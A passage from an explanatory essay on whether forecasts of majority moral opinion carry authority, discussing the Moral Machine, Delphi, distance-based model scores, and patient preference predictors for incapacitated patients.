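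Condorcet's result also can't support both majorities when two groups disagree. In the example at the start, 55% of people over 60 call the refusal wrong and 70% of people under 30 call it acceptable. If each group had thousands of independent judges, all better than chance, both majorities would almost certainly be right. But they can't both be right if they are answering the same question and it has one correct answer. So in at least one group, people must share a bias or do no better than chance. Accurate forecasts for both groups would show that they disagree, but not which group's judgment is unreliable.

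Agreement between groups with different prejudices is better evidence that a view is correct than a majority within one group. For example, all 42 countries in the trolley study ranked the three sacrifices in the same order. But Awad and colleagues suggest that this order comes from basic cognitive processes, and if so, the countries may all share the same bias.

### Majority opinion as authority

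A democratic decision can bind people who think it is mistaken, whether or not the majority is right. Someone who considers a tax unfair still has to pay it, and most people accept this because everyone had a vote, could try to persuade others, and can help remove the government at the next election.

A forecast of people's answers does not have the authority of a vote. Even if a forecaster had called the last twenty elections correctly, that would not justify cancelling the next one. The people whose views a model predicts may not know that it has done so. They have had no chance to hear the other side or object to how the question was put, and they can't withdraw the predicted answer. Dao-Sy and colleagues similarly warn, about their own method, that matching a population's answers does not show that its majority ought to govern.

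The best reply is that forecasting people's views may be better than leaving them out entirely. There is no time to consult people before a self-driving car crashes. A hospital committee writing its guidelines may include nobody from a small religious community, and a forecast that most of that community would object to a rule could prompt the committee to ask its members. This is a good use of a prediction, and it doesn't require the prediction to have any authority. The danger is that an easily obtained forecast makes it easier to skip consulting people. In Ratto's tests, models were least accurate for people with low incomes and little education, so the forecasts would be worst for the people who already have the least say.

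Even a real vote has limits. Most people think individuals have rights that a majority may not override, and Feffer and colleagues showed that averaging can leave a minority with less than its share of decisions. Judging that an act is wrong also doesn't settle whether to act on that judgement. For example, if refusing to help the brother is wrong, it doesn't follow that the sibling's bank should transfer the money.

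### The dispute over the Moral Machine

Awad and colleagues collected 40 million decisions about crashes, but they wrote that policymakers need not follow public opinion by letting cars favour children, let alone women, athletes or executives. They gave practical reasons for consulting the public. People may refuse to use self-driving cars if ethicists agree on rules that citizens reject, and a government that gives children no priority must be ready to explain that choice when a car sacrifices a child. The researchers compared their results with a German ethics commission's 2017 rules, which forbid choosing between victims by personal features such as age or sex.

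Critics thought even this gave the data too much weight. In *Why the Moral Machine Is a Monster* (2019), Abby Everett Jaques argues that the experiment presents the car's behaviour as a series of individual choices when it is a policy. If millions of cars favour fit people, every overweight pedestrian faces a slightly higher risk on every walk, even though the rule might look like a tie-breaker in a single crash. Someone who chose to spare a jogger in the experiment may never have considered that wider effect.

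In *The Immoral Machine* (2020), John Harris argues that public preference doesn't establish what is morally permissible. On his reading, the Moral Machine researchers want to find out what the public prefers, then treat public agreement as moral permission for manufacturers to program cars to spare some people and condemn others. In *The Dark Side of the "Moral Machine"* (2021), Hubert Etienne objects to settling any ethical question by combining votes. He credits the experiment with making the public aware of the ethics of self-driving cars, but thinks it narrowed the discussion to one kind of dilemma.

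Harris attributes to Awad and colleagues a stronger conclusion than they drew in their paper. But the worry had some basis, because Awad was also on the team, led by Noothigattu, that proposed having cars choose victims using the average of Moral Machine visitors' weights, at least where no law specifies what to do.

In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice* (2021), Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane argue that policymakers should take public preferences into account but not turn them directly into policy. In their view, policymakers should test these preferences against competing moral theories and look for a position in which public attitudes and principles fit together. Public attitudes should count for more where reasonable people disagree after reflection than where ethicists largely agree.

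A preference for saving more lives does well on such a test, because several theories support it for different reasons. A preference for saving executives over homeless people does badly, because it is hard to find a defensible principle behind it. The preference for saving the young is harder to judge. One can defend it by arguing that a child loses more years, or that an old person has already had a fair share of life, but it conflicts with the principle that everyone has an equal claim to rescue. The procedure leaves a lot to whoever picks the theories and decides when the fit is good enough, but it gives a reason to follow some predicted majorities and overrule others.

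### Delphi and the word "wrong"

A similar dispute followed the release of Delphi, the online demo whose users supplied the situations for Kaleido. Jiang and colleagues, who described it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), trained a language model on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly from crowdworkers in the United States. Users could type in an action and get a verdict, for instance that helping a friend is good but helping a friend spread fake news is not. Users soon also got racist and anti-gay verdicts, and the team added warnings that Delphi was an experiment, not a source of advice.

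Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi as a descriptive system that estimated what people would say. Talat and colleagues replied in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that a system that answers "it's wrong" makes a moral judgement, however its developers describe it. They also objected that combining crowdworkers' answers turns the average view of one set of people into a general verdict, and that nobody is clearly accountable for the result. Ng and Kasneci use the phrase "tyranny of the mean" for the risk that datasets labelled mainly by Western annotators will flatten differences in values.

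One argument for Delphi is that AI systems already make choices with moral consequences, such as which requests to refuse, and an explicit model of people's judgements is at least open to inspection. This is a fair argument for building such models, but it only weakly supports presenting their output as verdicts. Someone can check the claim that "about 80% of American crowdworkers would call this wrong", and a reader can see who was asked. The training data can't support the claim "It's wrong" without one of the arguments about majorities.

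Delphi is an old and fairly small model, and current models would avoid most of its crude errors. But greater accuracy wouldn't answer Talat and colleagues' objection, which applies equally to a perfect estimate of what crowdworkers think.

### When distance from people becomes a moral score

When measuring models, researchers can also slip from describing the majority view to treating it as correct. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 language model configurations, nearly all from 2024 and 2025, with 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each judged 5,000 or 10,000 crash dilemmas. Takemoto calculated nine AMCEs for every model, one for each feature in the original experiment, and measured their distance from the worldwide human figures with the same kind of formula as MultiTP's misalignment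 score.

Larger models tended to be closer to people. The distance shrank in proportion to size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times larger was about 21% closer. At that rate, a model would have to be roughly a thousand times larger to halve the distance. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length before answering did better, especially among the smaller ones.

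These results are useful for showing how closely models imitate a particular set of people. But Takemoto also describes the shrinking distance as an improvement in "moral judgment quality", and recommends larger or reasoning models where "ethical failures" would have serious consequences. Takemoto acknowledges among the limitations that the distance measures agreement with a mostly Western sample, not with a universal moral standard, so it can't establish that a model has failed morally or that it is ethically reliable.

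Measuring a model by its distance from the majority view can penalize it for ignoring social status. Suppose two models match the human figures on the other eight features. One also shares the crowd's preference for sparing high-status people, with an AMCE of 0.3 (an invented figure), while the other ignores status. Their distances are 0 and 0.3, so the model that treats a homeless man and an executive alike looks morally worse. Yet most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to ignore status. A model that followed the German commission's rules would also be further from the human figures on age, sex and fitness.

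Ng and Kasneci use Moral Machine data more carefully. They call the country scores a descriptive baseline that can be revised, and say that their audit does not prescribe what is morally correct. This distinction matters in one of their scenarios, where a rehabilitation robot must choose whether to help a chief executive or a homeless patient first. Respondents in every ranked country leaned towards people of higher status, so a robot that copied any country's preferences would tend to help the executive first. They recommend combining such audits with limits based on people's rights.

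### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

The strongest case for acting on a forecast comes from medicine. When a patient can no longer decide, doctors in many countries try to do what she would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the ethical choice is to follow that decision. The moral claim is much more plausible here than on public questions, because the decision concerns her own body and life. The majority also doesn't have to be right, because the views of similar people are used only as evidence of what she would have chosen.

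When a patient can't make her own medical decisions, her relatives usually have to predict what she would choose. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 studies in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates (the people who would decide for them) answered hypothetical questions separately. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had picked them for the role or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

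Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, then tried a single rule for everyone, based only on the patient's medical condition. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise does not. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases. Surrogates, who knew the patient, were right in 78.4% in the same scenarios, which were probably easier than those in the full review.

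In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed tool, the Patient Preference Predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate the chance that an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would want a given treatment. Shalowitz and colleagues had already imagined a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. They argue that if 90% of similar men would refuse antibiotics, that is strong evidence that he would too.

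### The objection from bare statistics

*Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (Sharadin, 2018) compares the use of such predictors to a puzzle in law. Suppose 80% of the buses on a road belong to one company, and an unidentified bus injures a pedestrian. Many people think a court should not hold the company liable on that figure alone, even though the company is 80% likely to be responsible. One explanation is that the figure would be the same if another company's bus had caused the injury. Likewise, 90% of similar men would refuse antibiotics whether or not this man would.

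Sharadin concludes only that anyone who finds bare statistics troubling in court should also find them troubling at the bedside. But a court can dismiss a case if the evidence is of the wrong kind, whereas a doctor has to give the antibiotics or withhold them, and withholding them is also a decision about the patient. If no better evidence exists, ignoring the statistics means relying on a guess, and Shalowitz and colleagues report that physicians' guesses are even less accurate than surrogates'.

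The statistics also depend on the analyst's choices. In a 2019 commentary, *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, Sharadin asks which characteristics a predictor should include, how it should weigh them, and what to do when several reasonable models disagree. For example, a model based on age and religion might predict that a patient wants treatment, while one that adds education might predict that she does not.

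Ethnicity is a particularly hard case. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, which reflects both cultural differences and historical mistrust of medicine. If a man has no such order because he feared that doctors would give up on him too soon, his record doesn't show what he would choose in a hospital he trusted. A predictor trained on records like his would carry the effects of that fear into its predictions for other patients. Leaving ethnicity out could instead lead it to attribute the majority's preferences to Black and Hispanic patients.

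Another objection is that respecting patients involves more than reaching the right answer. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) discusses critics who think a decision should rest on the patient's own reasons and values. Others point out that a patient may care how people work out her wishes, and may not want anyone to infer them from her age and sex. Still, many patients seem to care more about accuracy than about the process. The paper cites a finding that only 21.8% still prioritized family involvement after learning how often relatives don't know what the patient wants.

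### Replacing the group with the person

Earp and colleagues propose a personalised predictor, or P4, to meet these objections. Developers would fine-tune a language model on a patient's emails, medical records, questionnaire answers or choices between hypothetical treatments, ideally with the patient's permission. Earp and colleagues give the example of a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. The original predictor might indicate that most young women like her would refuse further tube feeding, while a model trained on her own writing might predict that she would want it.

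Critics complain that a machine can't appreciate a patient's reasons, but defenders of the personalised patient preference predictor (P4) reply that relatives don't always know them either. If a husband correctly reports that his wife would refuse a ventilator, few people would say he had disrespected her just because he couldn't explain why. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, add that a model could point to evidence for people to assess, such as an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. This makes the P4 less vulnerable to the objection that it relies on bare statistics, since the man probably wouldn't have written that email if he had felt differently.

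Nobody has yet tested a full P4, but researchers have tested related tools. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues used more conventional machine learning and data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One version used demographics, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third used richer personal information. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and accuracy reached 70.6%. How impressive this is depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation, because if 65% did, predicting "yes" for everyone would be right 65% of the time.

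In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether GPT-4, a model from 2023, could predict the choices of 50 artificial patients they had generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each choice was between two treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects on daily life and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the others correctly 70.5% of the time. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

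| Predictor | Decisions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates, 2006 review | 151 hypothetical scenarios | 68% |
| Surrogates, Shalowitz and colleagues | Selected life-saving treatments | 78.4% |
| One rule for everyone, Shalowitz and colleagues | The same treatments | 78.5% |
| Machine learning, Starke and colleagues | Resuscitation, Swiss sample | Up to 70.6% |
| GPT-4, Cheng and colleagues | Cancer treatments, artificial patients | 70.5% |

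The rows aren't directly comparable, because some decisions are easier to predict than others. Still, they suggest that predictors can already match relatives, but not that personal data gives the predictors a large advantage. In a later project, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues still consider it unclear whether language models can predict how individual patients differ from the average. Stronger current models may do better than GPT-4, but only tests on real patients' choices would show by how much.

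Even those tests are limited because, as Earp and colleagues explain, nobody can check a prediction against the wishes of a patient who can't express them, and a patient who recovers may think differently than she did before. Researchers therefore rely on hypothetical choices by healthy or recently healthy people. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, so a prediction that exactly matched a patient's answer last year could be wrong today.

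### Acting on an uncertain forecast

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported the use of predictors. Surrogates generally still wanted to control how decisions were made. The five who would not use a predictor had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would likely choose. Some surrogates feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care or that the tools would be biased against minorities.

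A predictor is most useful for a patient with no relatives and no written instructions, because even a forecast from strangers' answers may be the best evidence available. Doctors still shouldn't decide by majority. If 55% of similar patients would refuse a treatment, withholding it from all of them goes against the wishes of the other 45%, and the mistake may be fatal. Treating a patient who would have refused is also a serious wrong, but doctors can often stop the treatment later if new evidence appears.

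The threshold for withholding treatment depends on how bad each mistake is. If wrongly withholding is k times as bad as wrongly treating, doctors should withhold only when the predicted chance of refusal is above

k / (k + 1)

The threshold is 80% when k is 4 and 90% when k is 9. The value of k doesn't come from the forecast, and the same value won't suit every patient. Shalowitz and colleagues note that most Americans consider a permanent coma as bad as death or worse. For someone who holds that view, being kept alive could be the worse mistake, which would put k below 1 and the threshold below 50%.
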